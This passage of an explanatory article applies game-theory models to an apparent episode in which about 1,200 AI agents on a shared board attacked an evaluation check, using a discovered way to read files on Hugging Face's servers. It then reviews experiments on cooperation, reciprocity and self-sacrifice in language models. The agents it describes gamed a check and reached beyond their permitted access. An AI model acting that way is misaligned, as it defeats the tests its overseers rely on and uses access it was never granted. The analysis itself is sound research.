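Just above the threshold, only some agents attack. If π is also above η / (ψ + η), which is one third in the first example, every agent attacks at some point, because its own fix is worth the risk even if it gives no weight to the collective benefit. Graber ran simulations with the first set of values and an invented pattern of arrivals. No agents attacked when π was 0.20, about two-thirds did at 0.28, and all did at 0.47.

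### Joining together without copying one another

On the board, the share of agents attacking stayed at about 22% for 32 hours. Early on July 11 an agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and over about 13 hours the share rose to 92%. This rise looks like a bank run, in which each withdrawal gives other customers more reason to withdraw. Economists call such actions strategic complements.

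In the first version of Graber's model, attacks are usually strategic substitutes: an agent has less reason to attack when others do. The more attackers there are, the sooner one is likely to find a general fix, which an agent that stayed out can use without having risked being caught. Graber shows that attacks can stop being substitutes when π is low, but in all the examples the paper reports, they are substitutes where agents are deciding whether to attack.

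A sudden rush can still happen if a public discovery changes every agent's prospects at once. When someone posts a better way in, ψ rises for everyone and the threshold falls. One later version of the model has no general fix, so the threshold is η / (ψ + η). In that version, η is 0.001, ψ starts at 0.0001 and each of six discoveries doubles ψ. The threshold starts at 0.91, falls to 0.56 after three discoveries and ends at 0.14 after six. An agent with a π of 0.6 might stay out at first and join after the third discovery, because attacking has become worthwhile for it. Many agents with similar beliefs would join at about the same time, even if none of them cared what the others did.

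### Where the first version failed

Graber compared the model with the published record of when each of 1,206 agents read the board and started attacking. The first version got the overall share of attackers and the time of the jump roughly right, but little else. It predicted how many agents had joined by each hour less accurately than a simple S-shaped curve that wasn't based on any theory.

The model's most serious failure was that it did not reproduce the early plateau. Graber tried thousands of parameter combinations, and none produced a lasting minority of attackers. The agents in the model all had the same belief and saw the same news, so they also tended to join the attack in one large wave. Among agents that arrived on July 11, the model predicted that those with less budget would attack, but the actual attackers had far more budget than the non-attackers.

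Graber first tried letting the attackers make the discoveries that drew others in. This didn't work, because only agents who were already attacking could make a discovery, so a discovery couldn't start an attack. In most runs the breakthrough came after the surge it was supposed to cause, typically 11 hours later. In a version with a series of discoveries, agents also preferred to wait for others to make them.

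Graber then entered the times of the six real discoveries as data instead of having the model produce them. This reproduced the overall share, the time of the jump and the attackers' larger budgets, but at least 260 agents still joined in a single hour. Spreading out the agents' beliefs mostly fixed this. Agents with a very high π attack from the start and form the plateau, agents with a very low π never attack, and the rest join in batches as the discoveries arrive. In a final change, agents no longer know in advance when the discoveries will come.

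| | July data | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Share attacking during the early plateau | 22% | No plateau | 21% |
| Time on July 11 when half of those present were attacking | About 09:30 | About 09:30 | About 11:30 |
| Share attacking late that evening | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
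| Attackers' median budget compared with non-attackers' | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

The final version is much closer to the data, although too few of its agents join the attack on the last evening. It is hardly a game any more, because the agents don't affect one another. They also give no weight to the collective benefit, and just respond to the same news with different beliefs. The pattern of joining is therefore no reason to assume that attackers cared about their peers. It doesn't show that they were selfish either, since helpful agents could have joined at the same times.

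Graber also assumed the spread of beliefs, which was chosen to fit the pattern of joining. The final version implies that roughly a fifth of the agents were more than 90% sure of the check. Someone with access to the transcripts could look for signs of this, but the public data record only when agents acted.

More importantly for self-sacrifice, the model describes only the last of Graber's three groups of agents: a dozen or so coordinators and experimenters who made the discoveries, around a hundred agents that reproduced and packaged them, and roughly 700 that used the results and joined the attack. It doesn't account for the discoveries, which came from a few coordinators and the agents working on their assignments, and it includes no agent that ends its own run so that others can learn from it.

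## Repeated dealings, reciprocity and reputation

A self-interested agent may also help others because it expects to meet them again. Agents on the July board dealt with one another for days, so they could have given some of their help to get favours later. Helping for this reason can benefit an agent under conditions that are fairly easy to meet, but those conditions don't hold when the agent is about to end its own run.

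### When cooperation pays

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player receives a utility of T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. After each round, another follows with probability δ, called the discount factor because a payoff one round away is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now.

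Both players use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. A player that keeps cooperating expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player that defects gets T once and P in every later round, which comes to

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

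δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, a cooperator expects 30 points and a defector 14. If δ is 0.2, the cooperator expects 3.75 and the defector 5.25. The threat to defect forever is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

Grim trigger illustrates a more general result called the folk theorem. If the game has no known end and the players are patient enough, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. In this game a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting. The players can therefore sustain mutual cooperation, but also an arrangement in which A always cooperates and B defects every fourth round, giving A an average of 2.25 and B 3.5. Permanent mutual defection is an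 equilibrium too, so repetition makes cooperation possible for self-interested players but doesn't guarantee it.

### Reputation and punishment

On a board with about 1,200 agents, the agent that receives help often isn't the one that can return it. In indirect reciprocity, agents help those with a good reputation, so a helper's reward comes from third parties. Suppose helping costs c and gives the recipient b, and agents help everyone except those they know to be shirkers. Each agent knows another's reputation with probability q. If agents give and receive equally often, a reliable helper gains b − c per round. A shirker pays nothing but gets help only from agents that don't know its reputation, so it gains (1 − q) × b. Helping pays if

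b − c > (1 − q) × b, or q > c/b.

If helping lowers an agent's chance of passing by 0.02 and raises the recipient's by 0.1, q has to be above 0.2.

Agents could build reputations on the board because a name usually referred to the same agent throughout. These reputations weren't secure, since anyone could post under any name. On July 13, after one agent had accidentally posted in another's name and triggered an unwanted action, agents began to sign messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues found at least 19 agents that published keys and 429 signed messages, under 1% of the total. The investigators think the scheme's inventor mainly wanted agents to be able to prove who was giving an order. Signing also began more than a day after a large share of the agents had stopped running, so it can't have supported the earlier sacrifices.

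Costly punishment can also give agents a self-interested reason to cooperate. In the four-agent public goods game, an agent that keeps its 10 units while the others contribute gains 5 units. If each of the other three gives up 1 unit to take 3 away from it, it loses 9 and would have done better to contribute. But each punisher would rather leave the punishing to the other two, whose combined fine of 6 would still exceed the 5-unit gain. Self-interested agents will therefore punish reliably only if they expect to suffer later for failing to.

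### The last-round problem

All three mechanisms depend on what happens after the agent acts. If an agent ends its own run, δ is 0, nobody can return the favour, and a good reputation is useless to it.

Threats also can't give an agent that cares only about its score a reason to end its own run. Its peers could punish a refusal by withholding help or sabotaging its work, but ending the run already guarantees a score of 0, the lowest possible. Even if they could make certain that it failed, the agent would be indifferent between refusing and obeying. Threats can work for smaller sacrifices. An agent with a 0.6 chance of passing might accept a 5% risk of ruining its run, which lowers that chance by 0.03, to avoid losing help that makes a bigger difference.

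A prior agreement has the same weakness. Suppose each of the 101 agents in the worked game has a 0.6 chance of passing, and they agree to draw lots to decide which one will end its run for the others. Before the draw, each faces an expected loss of about 0.006 (0.6/101) and an expected gain of about 0.010 (0.01 × 100/101), so all of them should want the agreement. After the draw, the loser can keep its 0.6 chance by breaking the agreement, and nothing later can compensate it for honouring the agreement.

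The same reasoning can undo cooperation in earlier rounds, a process called backward induction. If both players know that round ten is the last, each should defect in it. Defecting in round nine then can't make round ten any worse for either player, so each should defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round.

Reciprocity could still explain a sacrifice if the agent has some chance of surviving it. Suppose an agent with a 0.02 chance of passing runs an experiment that has a 50% chance of crashing it. If it survives, grateful peers will help it and raise its chance of passing to 0.1. Running the experiment raises its expected score from 0.02 to 0.05, so a purely selfish agent would run it. This might explain some of the riskier experiments in July, but not the reporting programs that agents left behind. One agent considered whether it would keep its tools after submitting, concluded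 that submission usually ends the run, and left the program anyway.

Other explanations don't assume pure self-interest. An agent might return a favour it has already received, but doing so can't improve its score, so it must value reciprocity in itself. Likewise, an agent that keeps a promise, as KAM1196A resolved to do, must value keeping its word even when breaking it would have no consequences.

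An agent may cooperate out of habit. If it was rewarded for cooperating in many repeated interactions during training, it may have learned simply to cooperate, without learning to stop when no further interactions remain. The habit may have increased its reward during training, but an agent that follows it in a last act isn't maximising its own score. The main model's training to collaborate could have given it such a habit.

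The board shows little sign that agents kept careful track of favours. Wijk and colleagues found a few explicit trades, including one agent's offer to run a helpful process for another in return for the same, but trades were a very small share of the activity. They also noticed no free-riding.

Few trades and little free-riding could mean that agents helped unconditionally, or that they expected help in return without spelling out the terms, as people in close communities often do. The timing of the help is better evidence, because self-interested agents should become less helpful as their budgets run out. Yet the agents that volunteered to leave reporting programs on July 9 were near the end of their budgets, and others made an effort to pass on what they knew before they stopped.

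### Do language models reciprocate?

Researchers have tested language models in repeated games played for points. The theory predicts play in these games only if the points represent the model's utility. If they do, the model's play should depend on the chance of another round, the gain from defecting and what the other player does.

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) worked out each model's strategy by asking what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the two moves had neutral labels. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four always defected after cooperating with a defector. GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger exactly. Claude Sonnet 4 was more forgiving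 and returned to cooperation after mutual defection.

These are recognisable forms of reciprocity, but the models differed in how they responded to incentives. When Pal and colleagues told them the game had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 didn't change their strategies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the end grew more likely, which is the right direction, but neither reached an equilibrium. Llama 3.3 did, because it played grim trigger throughout, which is an equilibrium as long as δ is at least 0.5, and a 50% chance of ending makes δ exactly 0.5.

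Pal and colleagues also had the models play games of exactly ten rounds, in all 15 possible pairings. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game. The other four models cooperated in every round, even though defecting in the last round would have earned them at least one more point whatever the other player did. No model defected before the last round, although backward induction would require it. Last-round cooperation is therefore common among language models, but here it lost the player only a couple of points, not its whole score.

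A model can reciprocate less in actual play than its answers suggest. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 ten-round games in which each of five models played against a copy of itself. They multiplied all the payoffs by a number between 0.01 and 1,000. This scaling shouldn't affect play, because the multiplier cancels out of (T − R)/(T − P), and backward induction leads to defection at any scale.

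Changing the scale affected how often every model cooperated. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 varied only between 37% and 45%. The same change often made some models cooperate more and others less. The size of the effect also depended on the language of the prompt. Han and colleagues don't attribute this difference to language alone, because the Chinese and Arabic versions described penalties and then asked the model to maximise a reward.

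All five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on the other player's. Four were still more likely to cooperate after the other player cooperated, but Qwen3-235B was less likely to. Qwen3-235B also cooperated far more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". A cooperation rate from one such experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a model values.

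### Competition and larger groups

Rivalry between groups might strengthen reciprocity within them. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested this with three small models in tournaments of six players. In one version, everyone played repeatedly against everyone else for a personal score. In another, two teams of three competed and players met only members of the other team. The last version combined the two, so players met both teammates and rivals. The figures are the average rates of cooperation:

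| Model | Repeated play | Team competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cogito 14B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most when both conditions were present, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. But the prompts also changed the agents' goal from the highest personal score to the highest group score, or to both. Two teammates earn 6 points together if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that wants a high group score should therefore cooperate with a teammate whatever the teammate does, even if it expects nothing in return. The experiment can't separate the effect of reciprocity from the effect of this change of goal. Cogito, which did worst on questions about the game, cooperated most when it met only rivals.

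Reciprocity is harder to sustain in large groups, where a player can't withhold cooperation from one defector without also hurting everyone else. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to write either selfish or collectively minded strategies as programs. They ran each program against every possible history of play by three opponents over seven rounds. In the public goods game, Claude Haiku 4.5's collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. The collective strategies were often conditional. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's, for example, were closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three opponents had cooperated in the previous round.

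Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of higher-scoring users. In public goods games with four players, the population reached 65% of the possible range of group payoffs. With 64 players it reached only 4%, as selfish strategies took over. This is partly because a contributor's own return on each unit falls from 0.5 to about 0.03, which makes defecting more tempting. Even if individual models don't calculate their incentives well, competition between them can favour those that contribute less.

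### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

In the collective-risk dilemma, players pay to avert a shared disaster. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave each of six players 40 units and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of 120, all players lost their remaining units with a known probability. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. At a 10% risk, they would do better to contribute nothing and keep an expected 36 each. At a 90% risk, contributing nothing leaves each with an expected 4, so they should meet the target.

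Across 3,950 games, this difference had little effect on how much the models contributed. When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed close to an equal share at every risk above zero, while Grok 4.20 contributed much more. Four models also contributed when the risk was zero, which even concern for others can't explain, because a contribution then destroyed the contributor's own units and helped nobody. When asked separately, three models could usually identify which plan earned more at a given risk, but they contributed about the same anyway.

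Copies of Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the tenth, so they missed the target in 98% of games. They dropped out just as often when their contribution was needed to avert the disaster as when it wasn't. Although this looked like last-round defection, they were apparently responding to the round number rather than to what they stood to gain.

The models reacted to their partners, but in different ways. When they played with five scripted players that never contributed, the group could not reach the target. Claude Haiku 4.5 cut its total contribution to about 8 units, while Qwen3-235B raised its total to about 30, which is the opposite of reciprocity.

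Huynh and colleagues also tried telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered. The table gives average contributions per player:

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
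| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk, in line with the theory. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stopped contributing when there was no risk, but still contributed a full share to avert a 10% risk. A very cautious player might do the same, so this alone doesn't prove that the two models ignored their incentives.

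The payments at zero risk are harder to defend, and they fit the idea of cooperation as a habit. Stating the goal clearly overrode this habit in some models. When agents are deciding whether to end their runs, researchers could likewise tell some of them that only their own score matters. If those agents still gave up good chances of passing, a habit that gives way to a clear goal would be a less likely explanation.

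## Agents whose preferences include others' payoffs

An agent that gives up a good chance of passing, with no prospect of getting anything back, might care whether its peers pass. Economists faced a similar puzzle in people, who sometimes give money to strangers they will never see again. Many economists still assumed that people maximise a utility function, but used one that gives weight to what other players receive. Preferences of this kind are called other-regarding preferences.

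### Altruism and inequity aversion

The simplest version adds up the other players' payoffs and multiplies the total by a weight w:

U = x + w × (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

Here x is the agent's own expected score, and x₁ to xₙ are its peers' expected scores. The weight w is the same one that must exceed the break-even value, p/(nd), before an agent will end its run.

In the worked game, suppose w is 0.1 and each of the 100 peers starts with a 0.3 chance of passing. If the agent at p = 0.02 carries on, its utility is 0.02 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.02. If it ends its run, each peer's chance rises to 0.31 and the agent's utility is 0.1 × 31 = 3.10, so it ends its run. The agent at p = 0.6 gets 3.60 if it carries on and 3.10 if it ends its run, so it carries on.

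An altruist of this kind welcomes any gain to anyone else, but people often don't. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Many people reject small offers, although this costs them money and costs the proposer more.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes. In their model, player i in a group of N has the utility

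Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over all the other players. The first sum counts how far others are ahead of the player, and the second how far they are behind. The parameter α measures how much the player dislikes having less than others, and β how much it dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1, so nobody would throw away their own money just to lose a lead.

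According to *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), typical human values are about 0.6–1.0 for α and 0.2–0.3 for β. A person with an α of 0.8 would reject any offer below about 31% of the money.

If the agents in the worked game have an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.25, the agent at p = 0.02 carries on. Carrying on leaves it 0.28 behind each peer, with a utility of 0.02 − 0.8 × 0.28 = −0.204, while ending its run leaves it 0.31 behind, with a utility of −0.248. The gain from carrying on is (1 + α)p + αd, which is positive for any p above zero. A larger benefit to the peers, d, makes the agent even less willing to end its run, because it would fall further behind them. The agent at p = 0.6 also carries on, and neither decision changes if the formula uses final passes and fails instead of chances.

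An inequity-averse agent can still prefer to make a smaller sacrifice for someone worse off. The table shows how four acts would change each kind of agent's utility. In the last two rows, the agent and one peer are the only players.

| Act | Altruist (w = 0.1) | Inequity-averse agent (α = 0.8, β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at 0.02 ends its run, raising 100 peers from 0.30 to 0.31 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
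| Agent at 0.6 ends its run for the same benefit | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| Agent at 0.6 gives up 0.05 to raise a peer from 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Agent at 0.6 gives free help, raising a peer from 0.7 to 0.9 | +0.02 | −0.16 |

The two agents choose differently in three of the four rows. The inequity-averse agent will give up more of its own payoff than the altruist will to help a weaker peer, but it refuses to help a peer that is already ahead, even when helping would not reduce its own payoff.

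In the July transcripts, KAM1196A wrote that "continuity and fairness says go", but a dislike of unequal outcomes would have been a reason not to go, because KAM1196A would have failed while the agents it helped passed. It may have used "fairness" to mean sharing risks fairly, or keeping its word.

### Promises, sympathy and commitment

A preference for keeping promises needs one more term. Suppose breaking a promise costs the agent k units of utility. An agent that has promised to end its run will then do so if

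w × n × d + k > p.

An agent at 0.6 will keep its promise if k is above 0.6, even if it has no concern for its peers. The agreement to draw lots, which failed among purely self-interested agents because the loser had no reason to honour it, can then work. If all 101 agents have a k above 0.6 and know this about one another, the loser will end its run, and all of them gain by joining the draw.

Unlike the benefit to peers, k doesn't depend on n or d. An agent that cares only about keeping its promise would therefore end its run even after learning that the information had become useless, whereas an altruist would no longer do so.

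The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in "Rational Fools" (1977) that motives like these don't belong in a single utility function. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if you try to stop someone being tortured because knowing about it makes you feel ill. If it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think it wrong and are ready to do something about it, that is commitment. Sympathy is in one sense self-interested, because helping the other person also relieves your own distress. Commitment can lead you to choose an option that you expect to leave you worse off than an available alternative. Sen's "rational fool" is a person whose single preference ordering has to represent their choices, their welfare and their view of what they ought to do.

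Economists usually reply that utility only ranks options in the order someone would choose them, and doesn't measure welfare. As long as a committed person's choices are consistent, a utility function can represent them, perhaps with a term like k. On this view, Sen is right that people don't always maximise their own welfare, but that doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

The reply succeeds, but it brings back the problem that almost any behaviour fits some utility function. A particular function is informative only if its weights also predict the agent's other choices.

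Sen's distinction can't be applied directly to AI agents, because nobody knows whether they have welfare. But it suggests checking whether an agent's sacrifice depends on how much its peers benefit. An agent acting out of concern for its peers should be more willing to sacrifice as the benefit to them grows, while an agent committed to a rule or a promise should sacrifice even when the benefit is small.

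Experiments with language models offer little support for a large, general k. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models public announcements in six one-shot games, then asked for their actual moves. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. They broke their word 27.7% of the time when doing so would help the group but lower their own payoff, and 38.4% of the time when it would raise their own payoff but hurt the group. But the models hadn't chosen these promises, and the prompts told them to maximise their final payout, so the experiment is a weak test of whether they would keep a promise of their own.

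In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three models state a private plan, announce a move and then act, over ten rounds. The same model ranged from perfect honesty in some games to almost never doing what it had announced in others. A fixed k allows for some variation, since lying raises an agent's payoff more in some games than in others. But this variation means that an agent's honesty in one game is poor evidence that it would honour a promise to end its run.

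### What models give up in games

With the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0), an altruist cooperates whatever the other player does if w is above two-thirds. *CoopEval* (2026) tested current models in four social dilemmas without repetition, contracts or any other support for cooperation, and they nearly always defected. This suggests that their w is low but not necessarily zero, because a much smaller w is enough when the agent gives up much less for the same benefit to the other player.

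Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, gave agents the chance to make smaller sacrifices of this kind. They placed 225 agents in a simulated city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. Agents get the highest utility in a block that is exactly half full, and they get more utility in a block slightly over half full than in one equally far below half.

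Suppose one block has 30 agents with a utility of 0.9 each, and another has 20 with a utility of 0.8 each. If an agent moves from the fuller block to the emptier one, its utility falls from 0.9 to 0.84, but the other 49 agents gain a total of 1.38. An altruist would make this move if w were above about 0.04. The same agent, with the same preferences, could therefore make this sacrifice but defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

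Li and colleagues sorted the moves by whether they raised or lowered the mover's utility and the city's total utility. They also ran the simulation with a message board where agents could post and like messages.

| Model | Altruistic moves, no board | Altruistic moves, with board | Egoistic moves, no board | Egoistic moves, with board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.5% | 33.9% |
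| o1-mini | 0.3% | 2.7% | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9% | 53.8% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures don't clearly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that some models are inherently altruistic and that others become more so under social influence. "Altruistic" moves include those that helped the city without reducing the mover's own utility, so they aren't all sacrifices. Li and colleagues also prompted agents to consider both their own utility and the city's, which invites altruism. And DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the supposedly altruistic models, made far fewer altruistic moves once it had a board.

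Public goods games require a larger sacrifice. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds with 20 tokens each per round. In each round, agents chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish one another. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. If all seven are in one group, each contributed token costs the contributor about 0.77 tokens and gives the others 1.37 in total. Without sanctions or future rounds, an altruist would contribute only if w, the weight on others' payoffs, were above 0.56.

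Ordinary language models contributed more than those trained to reason at length before answering. Llama 3.3 70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, and three other ordinary models gave between 13.7 and 14.9. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview gave 5.4 and 9.2. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning may lead models towards self-interested strategies.

Other results make this less likely as a general rule. OpenAI's o3-mini gave more tokens at higher reasoning settings (9.3 at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high). In the simulated city, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most altruistic moves. OpenAI's small reasoning models gave little in both experiments, but this could be due to how OpenAI trained them rather than to reasoning itself.

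The middling contributions are also hard to explain with a simple altruism weight. In this kind of game, an altruist should give all its tokens if w is above the threshold and none if w is below it, yet o3-mini at its medium setting mostly gave around half. An inequity-averse agent might do this to match what the others gave, and a self-interested one might do it to avoid punishment. The 15 rounds and the sanctions make it impossible to infer a weight directly from the contributions.

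### Changing the story and the stakes

An agent that puts a fixed weight on others' payoffs should make the same choice whenever the payoffs are the same, but the story around a game can greatly affect what models choose. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in MoralSim, which sets the prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game in business situations. In one situation, two partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In another, two competitors decide whether to protect users' privacy, and in a third, they decide whether to make a product less harmful to the environment.

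The moral stories raised cooperation in every model. GPT-4o cooperated 20% of the time in the neutral version and 68% with a moral story. Cooperation rates with a moral story ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. All nine models cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game.

Most models behaved best in the story with the signed contract. This would fit a preference for keeping promises, but the players in that story are also partners, while in the other two they are rivals. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated only 15% of the time in the moral stories, although about half its moves in the simulated city had been altruistic. The model gives up different amounts by helping others in the two settings, so a single weight on others' payoffs might explain some of this gap, but it can't explain why GPT-4o's behaviour changed with the story.

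Ultimatum offers vary just as much. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models to split sums from $10 to $10,000. People usually offer 40–50%. GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% on average, and the small Llama 3.2 model offered 67.9%. A selfish player may also offer a large share to avoid rejection, so a generous offer doesn't by itself show concern for the other player.

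Offers above half are harder to explain. An inequity-averse player would always prefer an even split, which gives it more money and removes the inequality. An altruist with a w below 1 would also prefer to keep more, and one with a w above 1 would give everything away. Llama 3.3 70B nearly gave everything away at the $10 stake, offering another AI about 92% when playing for itself. When it advised a human, its offer fell to about 20%. It may have been more willing to give away its own money than its user's, or it may have treated its own money as worthless.

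### When help costs nothing

An altruist that puts any positive weight on others' payoffs should help them when helping is free. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight models in groups of ten agents. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task required four pieces of information, mostly held by other agents. Agents could send copies of their information for free, and the prompt told them to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue.

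Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of what perfect cooperation would have achieved, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. To see whether o3 was unable or unwilling to cooperate, Yadav and colleagues automated each side of the exchange in turn. When the system sent every request for information automatically and o3 only had to answer, its groups reached 15%. When the system answered every request and o3 only had to ask and submit, they reached 95%, so o3 could do the work but didn't pass on the information others needed.

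A purely selfish agent would be indifferent between sending and withholding, so it might withhold by chance or neglect. An agent that disliked falling behind would have a reason to withhold. Small payments for sharing improved the results of models that had been withholding, which suggests that their own payoff influenced their choices despite the instruction to serve the group.

The test doesn't perfectly separate ability from willingness. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, yet its groups reached only 17% of the best result when requests were automated. The model may have had trouble handling so many requests at once.

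These groups behaved very differently from the July agents, who posted discoveries and corrections for one another without obvious reward. A tendency to help evidently does not come automatically with greater capability, so the July agents' training or situation must have contributed to it.

### One weight or several

A more direct test of whether a model has a stable weight is to estimate it in one setting and use it to predict choices in another. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did this for three open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Leaving out a term for environmental effects, their utility function is

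U = m × [(1 − a) × X + a × Y] − e × |X − Y|,

where X is the model's own payoff and Y its partner's. The altruism parameter a is the partner's share of the weight on money, so a = 0 is pure self-interest and a = 0.5 values both players equally. The parameter e measures dislike of inequality, and m sets the importance of money. Abels and colleagues also allowed for short-sighted planning, repeated moves and random errors, so that they wouldn't mistake a blunder for a preference.

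They first gave the models 15 kinds of choice task, including some about how to divide money. Ten were established tasks and five were their own designs. All three models valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own. The models then played a public goods game, a collective-risk dilemma and a game about sharing a limited resource, and a was close to zero in all three. This difference between the choice tasks and the games remained in the last round, when the models had no future moves to plan. The weight on inequality was close to zero throughout.

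The two estimates lead to opposite predictions in the worked game. Both agents would end their runs if a is 0.5, which is equivalent to a w of 1, but neither would if a is zero, which is equivalent to a w of zero. Someone who measured only how a model divides money could badly misjudge whether it would sacrifice itself.

Preferences did carry over better from one strategic game to another. When Abels and colleagues gave models different personas, a description fitted to a model's choices in one game usually predicted its choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that it followed its persona perfectly. The personas also strongly affected the estimated weight a, which averaged 0.05 when they called for complete selfishness and 0.93 when they called for complete altruism. The games lasted at most five rounds and used scripted partners whose rules the model knew, so the weights might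 not carry over to a busy message board.

### Voting for one's own removal

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied a choice much closer to ending one's own run. Five agents share a fishery in GovSim, a simulation of a common resource, and each needs seven units of fish per round to stay in the game. When fish are plentiful, the lake can sustain a catch of 50 units per round, well above the 35 the agents need in total. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch falls to 28, enough for only four agents. The agents can write laws as computer code, including laws that remove a member, and vote on them.

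In live games, agents often proposed removing members but rarely voted for it, partly out of self-interest. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bills 85% of the time when they turned out to remove a peer, and 3% when they turned out to remove itself. One exception among the bills to remove several members at once in the harshest version was a law that removed four members, including the agent that wrote it. Three of those four voted for it, and that run was the only one in its group of 40 to reach the end without anyone starving.

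Rehm also gave eight models a fixed ballot on a law that removed one named agent, and varied the situation and the wording. The models accepted their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful, 8% when they were barely sufficient and 34% when the lake couldn't feed everyone. An altruist would accept removal more often as food runs short, because its removal then does more good. But an agent in a starving group also has less to lose, so these results don't show how much of the increase comes from concern for others.

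A one-sentence note affected the agents' choices more than scarcity did. In the harshest version, a note about duty to the community raised acceptance from 34% to 91%, while one about acting in one's own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Across all levels of scarcity, the duty note raised willingness to be removed by about 36 percentage points but willingness to remove a peer by only 6. This gap suggests that the note made the agents put the group ahead of themselves, rather than just making them favour removals more.

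The self-interest note had the reverse effect, raising support for removing a peer by 13 points and lowering support for removing oneself by 14. A note that the removed peer wouldn't survive lowered support for its removal by only 10 points, while a note that removals required evidence and a prior warning lowered it by 28. This difference looks more like respect for a procedure than concern for the peer's payoff, which is closer to what Sen called commitment.

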